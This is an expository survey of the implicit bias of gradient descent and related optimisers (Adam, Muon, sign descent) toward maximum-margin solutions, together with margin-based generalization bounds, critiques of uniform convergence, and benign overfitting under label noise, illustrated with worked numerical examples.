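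In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tracked the network φ(wx + b) + φ(−wx + b) + g throughout training on the three-point example described earlier, which no linear classifier can fit. Every parameter setting that classifies all three points correctly satisfies |w| > |b|, a region they call the active cone. In this region, training amounts to logistic regression on features that change whenever b changes sign. If b falls to −|w| or below, both neurons are inactive on all three points, so the hidden weights stop changing and the summed loss cannot fall below about 1.91. Once inside the cone, a run either stays there or ends in this dead region.

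A run stays in the cone if η is at most half the initial |w|, or if η ≤ 1 and 2g < |w| + b at the start. Both conditions allow step sizes above the edge-of-stability threshold. Under either condition, the parameters converge to the maximum-margin direction, even though the loss does not decrease monotonically. If the two neurons have independent weights, even gradient flow can leave the corresponding region, and the guarantee holds only for starting points already close to the maximum-margin direction.

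Much larger steps can produce a catapult, in which the loss jumps and then falls sharply. Starting from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = −0.1 with η = 256, the first step raises the loss to about 96 and the second lowers it to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The normalised margin is then 0.115, about a quarter of the maximum of 0.447. The gradient is now too small for the margin to reach its maximum in practice, as in the linear classifier with a large step. Raising the lowest score by 1 would take about 140 billion more steps.

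A gentler alternative is to set the step size to η = κ|w|. If κ is at most 1/4, the run stays in the cone, and the loss falls like 1/(t ln t) instead of 1/t. The limiting direction is the same.

### Skip connections, bias terms and smooth activations

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend the margin theorems to networks of any depth that are only approximately homogeneous. They replace exact homogeneity with near-homogeneity of order M, which requires

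|θ · ∇f − M f| ≤ p′(‖θ‖),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most M with non-negative coefficients. The output and its gradient may also grow no faster than polynomials of degree M and M − 1. For an exactly homogeneous network, the left-hand side is zero by Euler's theorem.

Adding a skip connection v · x with trainable weights v to a two-layer ReLU network h, with both layers trained, gives f = h + v · x. Then θ · ∇f = 2h + v · x, so θ · ∇f − 2f = −v · x. This is at most R‖θ‖ in size, where R is the length of the longest input. The network is therefore near-homogeneous of order 2, because this error grows at most like ‖θ‖ while the output can grow like ‖θ‖².

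The second condition, strong separability, requires the summed loss to be below e^(−p_a(‖θ‖)) at some time, where p_a is a polynomial of degree at most M − 1 computed from p. For an exactly homogeneous network, p_a is zero and the condition reduces to Lyu and Li's threshold of 1 for the exponential loss. In the skip-connection example, p_a(‖θ‖) = R‖θ‖, so every training example must have a score above R‖θ‖. Since v · x cannot exceed R‖θ‖, the network would then fit all the labels even without the skip connection.

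Under these two conditions, gradient flow on the exponential loss increases a modified version of the normalised margin, and the direction of the weights converges. If the output is also continuously differentiable in the weights and its gradient is close to homogeneous, the limit is a KKT point of a margin problem. That problem uses the network's homogenisation, the limit of f(rθ)/r^M as r grows, instead of the network itself. Drabik and colleagues proved that skip connections remove all suboptimal KKT points, but the homogenisation in the example has no skip connection, so this benefit need not carry over to training without an explicit penalty.

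Many common architectures are near-homogeneous:

- fully connected networks with bias terms and ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, SiLU or Softplus activations;
- the image classifier VGG, and ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation;
- networks with SwiGLU activations, and attention layers that use ReLU or no nonlinearity in place of the softmax.

Normalisation layers and softmax attention do not meet the definition because their outputs are bounded, which would correspond to order zero. The theorem therefore does not cover standard transformers or most ResNets as practitioners train them.

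Strong separability is the harder condition to meet. If the homogenisation can fit the data, scaling up the weights always achieves it, because the scores grow like ‖θ‖^M and the requirement grows only like ‖θ‖^(M−1). Cai and colleagues prove that training also achieves it, but their proof covers only a small leaky ReLU network with skip connections on symmetric, linearly separable data.

Depth also weakens the conclusion. The relative gap between the modified and the normalised margin shrinks like (ln t)^(−1/M), ignoring constants. At t = 10⁶ this factor is 0.27 for M = 2. For a 50-layer ResNet, which has M = 50, it is 0.95, and even at t = 10¹⁰⁰ it is 0.90, so no training run of a network this deep gets close to the limit the theorem describes.

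The same conclusions hold for gradient descent with any constant step size η, if the network is twice differentiable and the loss falls below a threshold proportional to 1/η. The differentiability condition again excludes ReLU networks.

### Random batches and ReLU

*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) analyses ReLU networks trained with constant steps and random batches, a combination the smooth results leave out. It covers fully connected and convolutional networks without bias terms, trained with the exponential or logistic loss. The update may use any fixed value for the slope of ReLU at zero, as standard software does. In this setting, the normalised margin converges to a positive limit and the direction of the weights approaches the set of KKT points.

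The step size can be constant because the weights grow and the gradient shrinks, so each step changes the direction of the weights less and less. This change decays as a power of the number of steps. The random errors from the batches average to zero, and their effect on the direction also fades. If the solution were at finite weights, constant steps would usually keep the weights fluctuating around it.

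The theorem assumes that the normalised margin stays above some positive number throughout late training. Lyu and Li only assume that the loss is low at one moment, because their smoothed margin cannot fall afterwards. With random batches and kinks, a single bad step could undo the fit, and no finite run can rule this out. The theorem also gives no rate, and the direction of the weights might keep drifting among KKT points instead of settling on one.

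### Steepest descent, Adam and Muon

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Other measures of length give other steepest-descent methods. Sign descent measures a step by its largest entry, so it changes every weight by the same amount. Coordinate descent uses the sum of the entries' absolute values, so it changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

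A linear classifier with a single training example, x = (2, 1) with label +1, shows the consequence. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent moves along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). The table gives the example's score divided by each measure of the weights.

| Method | Direction | Score / Euclidean length | Score / largest entry | Score / sum of entries | Label given to (1, −1.5) |
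|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | **2.24** | 2.5 | 1.67 | +1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | **3** | 1.5 | −1 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | **2** | +1 |

Each method finds the largest margin in its own norm, and the resulting classifiers can label a new input differently. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a general version of this for homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks, in the limit of small steps. Once the summed exponential loss is below 1, every steepest-descent method increases a smoothed margin measured in its own norm, and every limit direction is a KKT point of the margin problem in that norm. This also explains why sign descent reached a tiny Euclidean margin in Fan and Szepesvári's experiment, where it was maximising the margin in a different norm.

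Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1 for every weight that matters, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and replaces the averaged gradient, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ, so all singular directions receive equal steps. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (February 2026) shows that Adam is biased towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight in absolute value, and Muon towards a large margin relative to the largest singular value of any layer. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam the remaining parameters, the norm used to measure the margin also depends on the ratio of their learning rates.

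These results assume infinitesimal steps, a learning rate that decays fast enough and weights whose direction converges with a positive margin. They also assume smooth activations such as squared ReLU. The proof extends to ReLU if the neurons' on-off patterns eventually settle. In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, the patterns apparently did not settle, and Nguyen and colleagues also saw patterns switching late in training.

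The predicted ordering still appeared in both kinds of network. When they were trained to tell even digits from odd on 2,048 examples, normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest margin relative to singular values. Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest margins relative to the largest weight.

In practice, Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator, typically 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, the denominator stops adapting and Adam acts like gradient descent, which is why an earlier analysis found that it maximises the Euclidean margin. Tsilivis and colleagues observed both behaviours on a pair of digits. After fitting the data, Adam first increased the margin that sign descent favours, and turned towards the Euclidean margin only when the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, by which point most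 training runs would have stopped.

A larger margin in the right norm did not by itself improve predictions. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels from a sparse network, a task that suits coordinate descent. Training with coordinate descent from the start often gave good test accuracy, but the runs with good accuracy did not always have the largest margins. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent once the network had fitted the data helped only slightly, so most of the advantage came from early training, before the margin theorems apply.

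## What does a large margin guarantee about test error?

For a linear classifier, a large margin guarantees a low test error, whatever the dimension of the inputs. Suppose the classifier fits n training examples, drawn independently from one distribution, with normalised margin γ, and no input is longer than R. With high probability, its error on fresh examples is then at most of order

R / (γ√n),

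up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any distribution, and it does not matter how training found the classifier. Only the ratio γ/R counts, because stretching all the inputs stretches the margin equally. The fresh examples get their labels from the same source as the training examples. If that source is noisy, the bound concerns the error against noisy labels, not the clean test error.

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first bounds of this kind in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled their exact form. Let F be the share of training examples with margin at most γ. For inputs of length at most 1, the test error is at most

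F + c [ √(F ln(e/F) / (γ²n)) + ln(eγ²n) / (γ²n) ],

where c is an absolute constant. The formula leaves out terms that depend on the permitted probability of failure. If every example has a margin above γ, then F = 0 and only the last term remains. The rate is then R²/(γ²n), the square of the simpler bound. With γ/R = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the simple bound is 0.1 and the sharper one 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier lower bound shows that some distributions attain this error up to a constant factor. Other distributions can be far easier.

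### Why the dimension does not appear

The simple bound depends on how well linear classifiers can fit random labels. Let each label σᵢ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average score of a weight vector w of length 1 on these labels is w · (Σ σᵢxᵢ)/n, which is at most ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖/n. The squared length of the sum consists of the terms ‖xᵢ‖² and the cross terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ. The cross terms are zero in expectation, so the expected squared length is at most nR². The best average score is therefore at most about R/√n in expectation, regardless of the input dimension. Dividing by the margin γ that the classifier achieves on the real labels gives R/(γ√n).

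The proof of the sharper bound multiplies the weights and the inputs, all of length at most 1, by the same random matrix with k rows. The chance that this changes a score by more than γ/2 falls exponentially in γ²k, so k of order 1/γ², times a logarithm, is enough to preserve almost all the predictions. Rounding the projected weights to a grid leaves about e^(ck) different classifiers. A single classifier with true error ε fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so the chance that any of them does is at most e^(ck − εn). An error much above k/n, which is about 1/(γ²n) up to the logarithm, is therefore unlikely. The bound does not depend on the original dimension because the classifiers are counted after the projection.

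### Bounds for networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of the same shape for networks of any depth. For a ReLU network with weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, it adds to the share of training examples with raw margin at most γ a term of order

R K / (γ√n), where K = (∏ᵢ sᵢ) · (Σᵢ (rᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

again up to logarithmic factors. Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of Aᵢ, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and rᵢ is the sum of the lengths of its rows, one row per neuron. The product of the sᵢ limits how quickly the output can change as the input moves. Doubling the weights of one layer doubles both γ and K, so the bound does not reward mere scaling.

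The number of neurons appears explicitly only in a logarithm, but the norms can also depend on it. For example, rᵢ/sᵢ is √m if a layer consists of m identical neurons.

One bound for two-layer networks uses the variation norm, which is closer to the normalised margin that gradient flow increases. A function with variation norm 1 is a weighted average of single neurons of fixed size, so it cannot match random labels better than the best single neuron does. If its margin is γ₁, the bound on its test error is again of order R/(γ₁√n).

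Bartlett and colleagues tested their normalisation on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by K and a measure of the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller with random labels. With true labels, the normalised margins were far larger for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10, as expected, since CIFAR-10 is the harder task. An explicit penalty on the weights did not visibly increase the normalised margins.

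### Labels that depend on a few directions

Chizat and Bach found a case in which training both layers has a provable statistical advantage. Project the training inputs onto an r-dimensional subspace and measure the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. Let Δ be the value of this distance for the best subspace, and assume that it holds for every training set the distribution can produce. The maximum-margin classifier in the variation norm, which wide networks approach when both layers train, then has a test error of at most order

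(1/√n) · (R/Δ)^((r+3)/(2−ε))

for any ε between 0 and 1, plus smaller terms. The constant depends on r and ε. The full input dimension d affects this expression only through R. The kernel machine that results from training only the output layer satisfies the same bound with r = d. If the labels depend on 2 of 15 dimensions, the exponents are about 2.5 and 9.

The advantage comes from the margin. A network can put all its weight on neurons that point within the relevant subspace. The other coordinates then have no effect, so the margin is as large as on the projected data. A kernel machine cannot do this, so its margin can shrink as d grows. The experiments suggest that the kernel machine predicts worse, though comparing two upper bounds does not prove it.

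Chizat and Bach ran their nine-disc comparison, described earlier, varying the number of examples at dimension d = 15 and the dimension at 256 examples. Training both layers gave the lower average test error over 20 runs. The error still depended on d, which the theorem allows because R grows like √d.

The bound is far too large to predict these errors. All coordinates lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so with d = 15 no input is longer than 1.94. The discs are 1/8 apart, which makes R/Δ about 15.5. For 256 examples, the expression above is about 59 without its constant, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Chizat and Bach also note that the rate 1/√n is not the best possible, since the error can fall exponentially with n on such data.

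The theorem does not cover label noise. If some labels are flipped at random, two inputs with opposite labels can lie arbitrarily close together, so no positive Δ holds for every training set.

### What label noise does to the bounds

Label noise limits the margin of any classifier that fits all the training labels. With noise rate p, every classifier has an error of at least p on fresh noisy labels. For a classifier that fits the training labels, the bound R/(γ√n) must therefore be at least of order p, so the margin γ is at most of order R/(p√n). The sharper bound lowers this limit to R/√(pn), up to a logarithm. At p = 0.1, the two limits are 10R/√n and 3.2R/√n, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Both bounds reach 1 and become useless when γ falls to R/√n, so at a fixed noise rate the margin of such a classifier is never far above that value.

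The error against noisy labels is at least p, so any correct bound on it must be too. Such a bound is hard to turn into a useful bound on the clean test error E, which equals the noisy error minus p, divided by 1 − 2p. Suppose p = 0.1 and the classifier is perfect, so E = 0 and the noisy error is 0.1. A bound that overestimates the noisy error by a factor of three guarantees only that E is at most 0.25. With a factor of five, the guarantee is 0.5, which is no better than random guessing. Margin bounds have unspecified or large constants, so they cannot distinguish an excellent classifier from a mediocre one here.

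The term F in the bound of Larsen and Schalburg could help if the flipped examples had small margins and the rest had large ones. One could then choose a larger γ and accept F ≈ p. But on nearly orthogonal data the maximum-margin classifier gives every training example the same margin, flipped or not, so no such γ exists.

Orthonormal inputs, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, allow an exact calculation. The vector

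w = (1/√n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

has length 1 and gives every training example a score of exactly 1/√n. No other vector of length 1 does better, because the squares of its inner products with the n inputs sum to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/√n in size. The maximum margin is therefore 1/√n for every possible labelling, and R/(γ√n) equals 1. The bound has the same value for true labels, partly flipped labels and coin tosses.

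The labels affect the largest margin only slightly more in a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms. If the weights are scaled so that Σ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ = 1, the largest margin ranges from 1/√(2n), when half the labels are positive, to 1/√n, when all labels agree.

A classifier with such a poor bound can still predict well. For example, we can take a data distribution from *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) and flip 10% of the labels. Each input has a signal part, equal to 2u or −2u according to its clean label, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and D noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D. The signal has length 2/√n, and the noise has length about 5.7. We set D = 1024n and use the classifier w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the result of one gradient step from zero weights.

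- On a fresh input, the signal contributes 3.2 to the score for the clean label, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1. The clean test error is about 0.07%.
- On a training input, the example's own noise adds 32 to its score. Flipped examples score about 29 and the others about 35, so the classifier interpolates.
- The length of w is about 5.9√n, so the normalised margin is about 4.9/√n and R/(γ√n) is about 1.2.

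The bound exceeds 1 even before its constant, for a classifier that is almost always right.

### The case against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argued that this failure goes beyond margin bounds. Most proofs of such bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that, for nearly every training set, the training and test errors are close for all classifiers in some class at once. A smaller class gives a better bound, so Nagarajan and Kolter used the implicit bias of gradient descent to exclude most classifiers. They kept only those that the training algorithm produces on typical training sets, all of which have a test error of at most some tiny ε. They proved that the uniform convergence bound for this class is still at least 1 − ε.

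The proof uses the same distribution without label noise. Let S be a training set, and let S′ be the same set with the sign of every input's noise part reversed and the signal and label unchanged. S′ is as probable as S because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′, since the signal contributes 4 to each score and the reversed noise about −32. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction of training sets, but these must be the same sets for all classifiers. For most S, neither S nor S′ is among them. The bound must therefore hold for a classifier whose test error is almost zero but whose error on S′ is 1.

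One objection is that this gap is harmless, because the classifier does much better on fresh data than on S′, and a guarantee only has to rule out that it does much worse. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, but they reply that existing techniques are two-sided and not easy to make one-sided. A one-sided bound may not be useful either. The bound R²/(γ²n) is one-sided, since it limits only the test error, but in this example it is about 0.9.

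Another possible reply is to set the noise weights to zero and bound the simpler classifier that remains, which has few parameters, low test error and a small bound. However, this does not explain why the original classifier predicts well, and the theorem shows that uniform convergence cannot extend the small bound to it. The theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence can work for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on the weights.

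Two experiments suggest that the problem also affects trained networks. In the first, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The new dataset was as probable as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it, even though its test error was low and fell as the training set grew. Its decision boundary was simple overall but bent around the training points.

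In the second, they trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43) as the training set size n increased. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the spectral norms increased. With 16 times as much data, the error would be about a third as large, while the bounds would be more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

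### Does the margin predict test error in practice?

A bound that is numerically useless might still rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested this for 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. The main set had 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, differing in seven settings such as depth, learning rate and batch size. Jiang and colleagues trained them all to the same loss and compared each measure with the gap between training and test error. The table gives the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and the share of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly.

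| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the raw margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Norm of all weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Measure based on spectral norms | −0.537 | 23% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Best measure of sharpness | 0.484 | 74% |

The path norm adds up the squared products of weights along all paths from input to output. Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. The raw margin was a weak predictor overall, and its correlation depended strongly on which setting varied. The correlation was 0.758 when only the depth changed and −0.593 when only the dropout rate changed (dropout switches off random neurons during training).

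These rows do not include the normalised margin from the convergence theorems. According to Lyu and colleagues, the study's results were positive for a similar measure, the margin divided by the layers' Frobenius norms (the Euclidean length of all a layer's weights), and negative when spectral norms were used instead. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the share of random labels, because that changes the task. Their correlations therefore do not show how well any measure works under label noise.

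Averages over many settings can also hide failures in individual ones. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 generalization measures in 1.6 million ranking comparisons and found none that ranked networks reliably in every environment considered.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined changes to training settings that barely affect test error. For a ResNet-50 on small images of clothing, switching the optimiser or changing the learning rate tenfold shifted the path norm by several orders of magnitude, and dividing the norm by the margin did not make it stable. The inverse margin was steadier. Under both optimisers, it fell early in training and then stayed close to its minimum.

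Zhang and Louis also varied the share of corrupted labels, using 10,000 training images in two classes. As more labels were corrupted, the path norm fell when they used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, but rose with a learning rate of 0.1. A low norm is therefore not a reliable sign of clean labels or an easy task.

Part of the instability comes from normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that such a network can compute the same function at every step under two training schedules, while its weights under one schedule grow exponentially relative to its weights under the other. Any measure that divides the margin by a norm therefore gives different values for identical classifiers. The two-layer networks in the margin theorems have no normalisation layers, so this problem does not affect them.

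One bound did rise smoothly with the share of wrong labels under a single fixed definition. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. Because the bound depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimiser, it cannot show whether a larger margin late in training helps or harms.

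## When does a large-margin classifier that fitted wrong labels still predict well?

A large-margin classifier can fit wrong labels and still predict well when the dimension is high enough for it to memorise each training example almost separately, and the signal shared by examples of a class is strong enough to outweigh the effect of this memorising on fresh inputs. Frei and colleagues made these conditions precise in 2023 for linear classifiers and leaky ReLU networks. Their key step is to show that, on nearly orthogonal data, the maximum-margin classifier is close to the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The test error of this simpler classifier is easy to work out.

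### The maximum margin as an average

Let r be the squared length of the longest training input divided by that of the shortest, R_max²/R_min². The data are ω-orthogonal if

R_min² ≥ ω r n maxᵢ≠ⱼ |xᵢ · xⱼ|.

A larger ω means inputs that are closer to orthogonal. A leaky ReLU network has only one KKT point when the near-orthogonality condition holds with ω = 3γ⁻³, where γ is the activation's slope for negative values. A weight vector is τ-uniform if it equals Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the coefficients sᵢ are positive and the largest is at most τ times the smallest. When τ = 1, the weight vector is proportional to the average of the yᵢxᵢ.

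For ω ≥ 3, the maximum-margin linear classifier is τ-uniform with

τ = r (1 + 2/(ωr − 2)).

If all inputs have the same length, τ is 3 at ω = 3 and 1.02 at ω = 100.

The proof uses only the KKT conditions, which give w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and a score of exactly 1 wherever λᵢ > 0. For the example with the largest multiplier, its own term adds at least λ_max R_min² to its score, and the other terms together can subtract at most a fraction 1/(ωr) of that. Since the score is 1, λ_max cannot be much above 1/R_min². Every other example must have a score of at least 1, and the terms from the rest of the data can contribute at most 1/(ωr − 1). Its own term must make up the difference, so its multiplier cannot be much below 1/R_max². An example with a flipped label therefore gets about the same weight as one with a correct label.

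For leaky ReLU networks with fixed output weights, half of them positive and half negative, the argument needs one more step. As noted earlier, all positive neurons share a weight vector v at the KKT point and all negative neurons a vector u, so the output is proportional to φ(v · x) − φ(u · x). Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so this difference has the same sign as (v − u) · x, and the decision boundary is linear. The KKT conditions make v − u proportional to Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. The step fails for ReLU, which outputs zero wherever both v · x and u · x are negative. For the leaky ReLU network, Frei and colleagues require ω ≥ 3γ⁻³ and obtain

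τ = (r/γ²) (1 + 2/(γωr − 2)).

Even for perfectly orthogonal inputs of equal length, this formula gives τ = 1/γ², which is 4 for γ = 0.5. For such inputs every score equals 1 and is the same constant times the example's multiplier, so all the multipliers are equal, whatever the slope γ. The factor 1/γ² therefore probably comes from the proof and not from the networks.

### Two clusters and ten wrong labels

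Suppose an input equals its clean label times a fixed vector μ, plus standard Gaussian noise z in d = 10⁷ dimensions. The training set has 100 examples, 10 of them with flipped labels. The average classifier is then

w = Σ yᵢxᵢ = (90 − 10) μ + Σ yᵢzᵢ.

The first part, 80μ, points in the best possible direction for this task. The second part only memorises the training set, as in the earlier example based on Nagarajan and Kolter's distribution.

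On a training example, this second part adds ‖zᵢ‖² ≈ 10⁷ to the score for the given label, right or wrong. The signal part adds 80‖μ‖² to the score for the clean label. The remaining terms are random, and their sum has a standard deviation of about √(nd) ≈ 32,000. A fresh input has no ‖zᵢ‖² term, so only the random terms can outweigh the signal.

| ‖μ‖ | Signal, 80‖μ‖² | Noise on a fresh input | Typical score of a flipped training example | Clean test error |
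|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 9,998,000 | 47% |
| 20 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 9,968,000 | 16% |
| 35 | 98,000 | 32,000 | 9,902,000 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 200,000 | 32,000 | 9,800,000 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The classifier fits all 100 labels by a wide margin in every row. Its predictions are close to chance when ‖μ‖ = 5 and almost perfect when ‖μ‖ = 50, but the largest normalised margin that any linear classifier can reach only rises from about 316 to about 319.

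The signal can also be too strong for this mechanism. Above ‖μ‖ ≈ 350, the signal 80‖μ‖² exceeds 10⁷ and the average classifier no longer fits the flipped training labels, which is the only reason its clean error is then tiny. The maximum-margin classifier still fits those labels by giving the flipped examples larger weights than the others, and it stops resembling the average classifier.

For ‖μ‖ = 50, the data in this example are ω-orthogonal with ω ≈ 7. This is large enough for the linear result (with τ ≈ 1.4) and for networks with γ of at least about 0.75. A network with γ = 0.5 needs ω = 24, and therefore a dimension of around 10⁸.

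### How strong the signal must be

Frei and colleagues prove a general version for k clusters. Each cluster has a mean vector and a clean label, and an input is the mean of a random cluster plus noise whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian. With δ for the permitted probability of failure and C for a large unspecified constant, they assume:

- at least Ck² log(k/δ) training examples;
- a dimension d of at least C n‖μ‖² for the longest mean μ, and at least C n² log(n/δ);
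- cluster means of length at least Ck √log(2nk/δ);
- nearly orthogonal means, with every ‖μ‖² at least Ck times the largest inner product between two of them.

Every KKT point then fits all the training labels, and its error against fresh noisy labels is at most

p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C k² d)),

where p is the noise rate and ‖μ‖ is now the length of the shortest mean. The constant in the exponent need not be the same as the one in the assumptions. The result covers noise rates up to 0.49 for linear classifiers and up to 0.49γ² for leaky ReLU networks of any width, from any initial weights.

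The exponent, like the numbers in the table, comes from comparing signal with noise. Only the roughly n/k training examples in a new input's own cluster help to classify it, so the signal is about (1 − 2p)(n/k)‖μ‖², while the noise is still about √(nd). The square of their ratio is n‖μ‖⁴/(k²d) times a constant. Two clusters at μ and −μ do not strictly satisfy the assumption on the means, since their inner product is −‖μ‖², but Frei and colleagues note that a small change to the proof covers them.

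The noise rate p that the classifier can tolerate depends on how unequal the examples' weights are. In the worst case, every flipped example in a cluster has the largest weight and every correct one has the smallest. The correct examples still outweigh the flipped ones if 1 − p > τp, or p < 1/(1 + τ), where τ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If the weights are nearly equal, almost half the labels can be wrong. The theorem guarantees tolerance only up to a noise rate of 0.49γ², which is about 12% for γ = 0.5 and 0.5% for γ = 0.1. Since the weights are equal for orthogonal inputs of equal length, networks with a small γ probably tolerate far more noise than the theorem guarantees.

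A related result does not assume clustered inputs. The inputs are Gaussian, with variance d^ρ in the first coordinate and 1 in every other coordinate, and the clean label is the sign of the first coordinate. Overfitting is benign when 1/2 < ρ < 1 and d is at least of order n^(1/(1−ρ)), up to logarithmic factors, which is n⁴ for ρ = 3/4. The lower limit on ρ keeps the signal, of order n d^ρ, above the noise √(nd), and the upper limit keeps the inputs nearly orthogonal. The excess error falls only like d^((1−2ρ)/2), or d^(−1/4) for ρ = 3/4, because some inputs always have a first coordinate close to zero and so carry almost no signal.

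These classifiers have no constant term. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) adds one and proves a similar theorem for noisy labels. With the constant term, the total variance of the noise must also exceed order n^(3/2)/p, times factors that depend on the tails of the distribution.

### When the signal is no stronger than the noise

A large margin does not help if the first coordinate has the same variance as the others (ρ = 0). Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) computed the exact test error of the maximum-margin linear classifier as d and n grow with ψ = d/n fixed (*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*). Their inputs are Gaussian, and the probability of the label +1 depends on θ · x for a fixed unit vector θ.

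A linear classifier can fit all the labels once ψ exceeds a threshold. Cover showed in 1965 that this threshold is 1/2 for coin-toss labels, and it is lower for labels that depend on the input. Above the threshold, the maximum margin and the test error both grow with ψ, and the test error tends to one half. In simulations with 800 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs, both quantities matched the formulas closely. The standard margin bound fails here because it is always above 1, even without its constant factor of 4, and it falls as the true error rises.

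The error rises because, for large ψ, the maximum-margin classifier is again close to Σ yᵢxᵢ. Even without label noise, the cosine of its angle to θ is about 0.8/√ψ. With 100 times as many dimensions as examples, the cosine is about 0.08 and the clean error about 47%. Extra dimensions make the labels easier to memorise, but here they also make the classifier align less closely with θ.

Montanari and colleagues considered two variants in which extra parameters help. In one, the label depends on many features and the classifier sees only some of them, so each added feature removes some of the apparent noise in the labels. With 400 examples and 800 relevant features, above the threshold, the error fell until the classifier had all 800 and rose when it was also given irrelevant ones.

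The other variant is a two-layer network in which only the output weights are trained, and its error decreases steadily as the network gets wider. Montanari and colleagues split the activation function into a linear part and a remainder, and replaced the remainder with independent noise. They conjectured, with support from experiments, that this changes neither the margin nor the test error in the limit. In the simplified model, each training example has its own noise vector. When the network is very wide, these vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the output weights can correct the score of a single example with only a small increase in norm. The result is equivalent to a linear classifier with a soft margin, which allows violations on some examples in exchange for a larger margin on the rest. Irrelevant inputs also help a classifier interpolate, but they dilute the signal, whereas extra random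 neurons do not.

### Fewer dimensions and an approximate margin

Near-orthogonality is a strong assumption, since n² ln n is about 7 million for 1,000 examples. *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with the much weaker requirement that d be at least a constant times n.

They train the hidden layer of a leaky ReLU network with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), where q is an example's score. This loss is zero once the score reaches 1, so training stops after finitely many steps, and the theorems for losses with an exponential tail do not apply. Instead, an argument like the classical one for the perceptron shows that, for a network with 2m neurons, the norm of the final weights is at most C/(γ√m) times that of the maximum-margin linear classifier. The rest of the proof uses only this bound and the fit to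 the training labels, so it would work for any training method that fits the labels with weights within a constant factor of the smallest norm. This is useful because gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the exact maximum margin very slowly.

An input in their model has length about 1. A fraction s of its squared length lies along a signal direction and the rest is Gaussian noise in the other directions. Suppose that b of the n training labels are wrong. If b is at most a small multiple of γ²n and s is at least of order 1/b, then the clean error is at most

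exp(−C γ² d/b).

Karhadkar and colleagues also prove a lower bound of exp(−C d/(γb)), with a different constant, when b is not too small. If s is below order γ³/d, the clean error is at least 1/8.

The signal strength s does not appear in either exponent, and the linear case shows why. The weight vector is a multiple a of the signal direction plus a noise part. The signal contributes √s·a to the score of every example, in favour of the clean label, and the noise part must overcome this amount to fit a flipped example. Fitting b flipped examples requires a noise part of length about √b·√s·a, which produces a random score of about √b·√s·a/√d on a fresh input. The ratio of signal to noise on that input is therefore about √(d/b), which does not depend on s because a stronger signal increases both scores by the same factor.

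The cluster bound behaves the same way at its limit. The bound holds when ‖μ‖² is at most of order d/n, so the exponent n‖μ‖⁴/d is also at most of order d/n.

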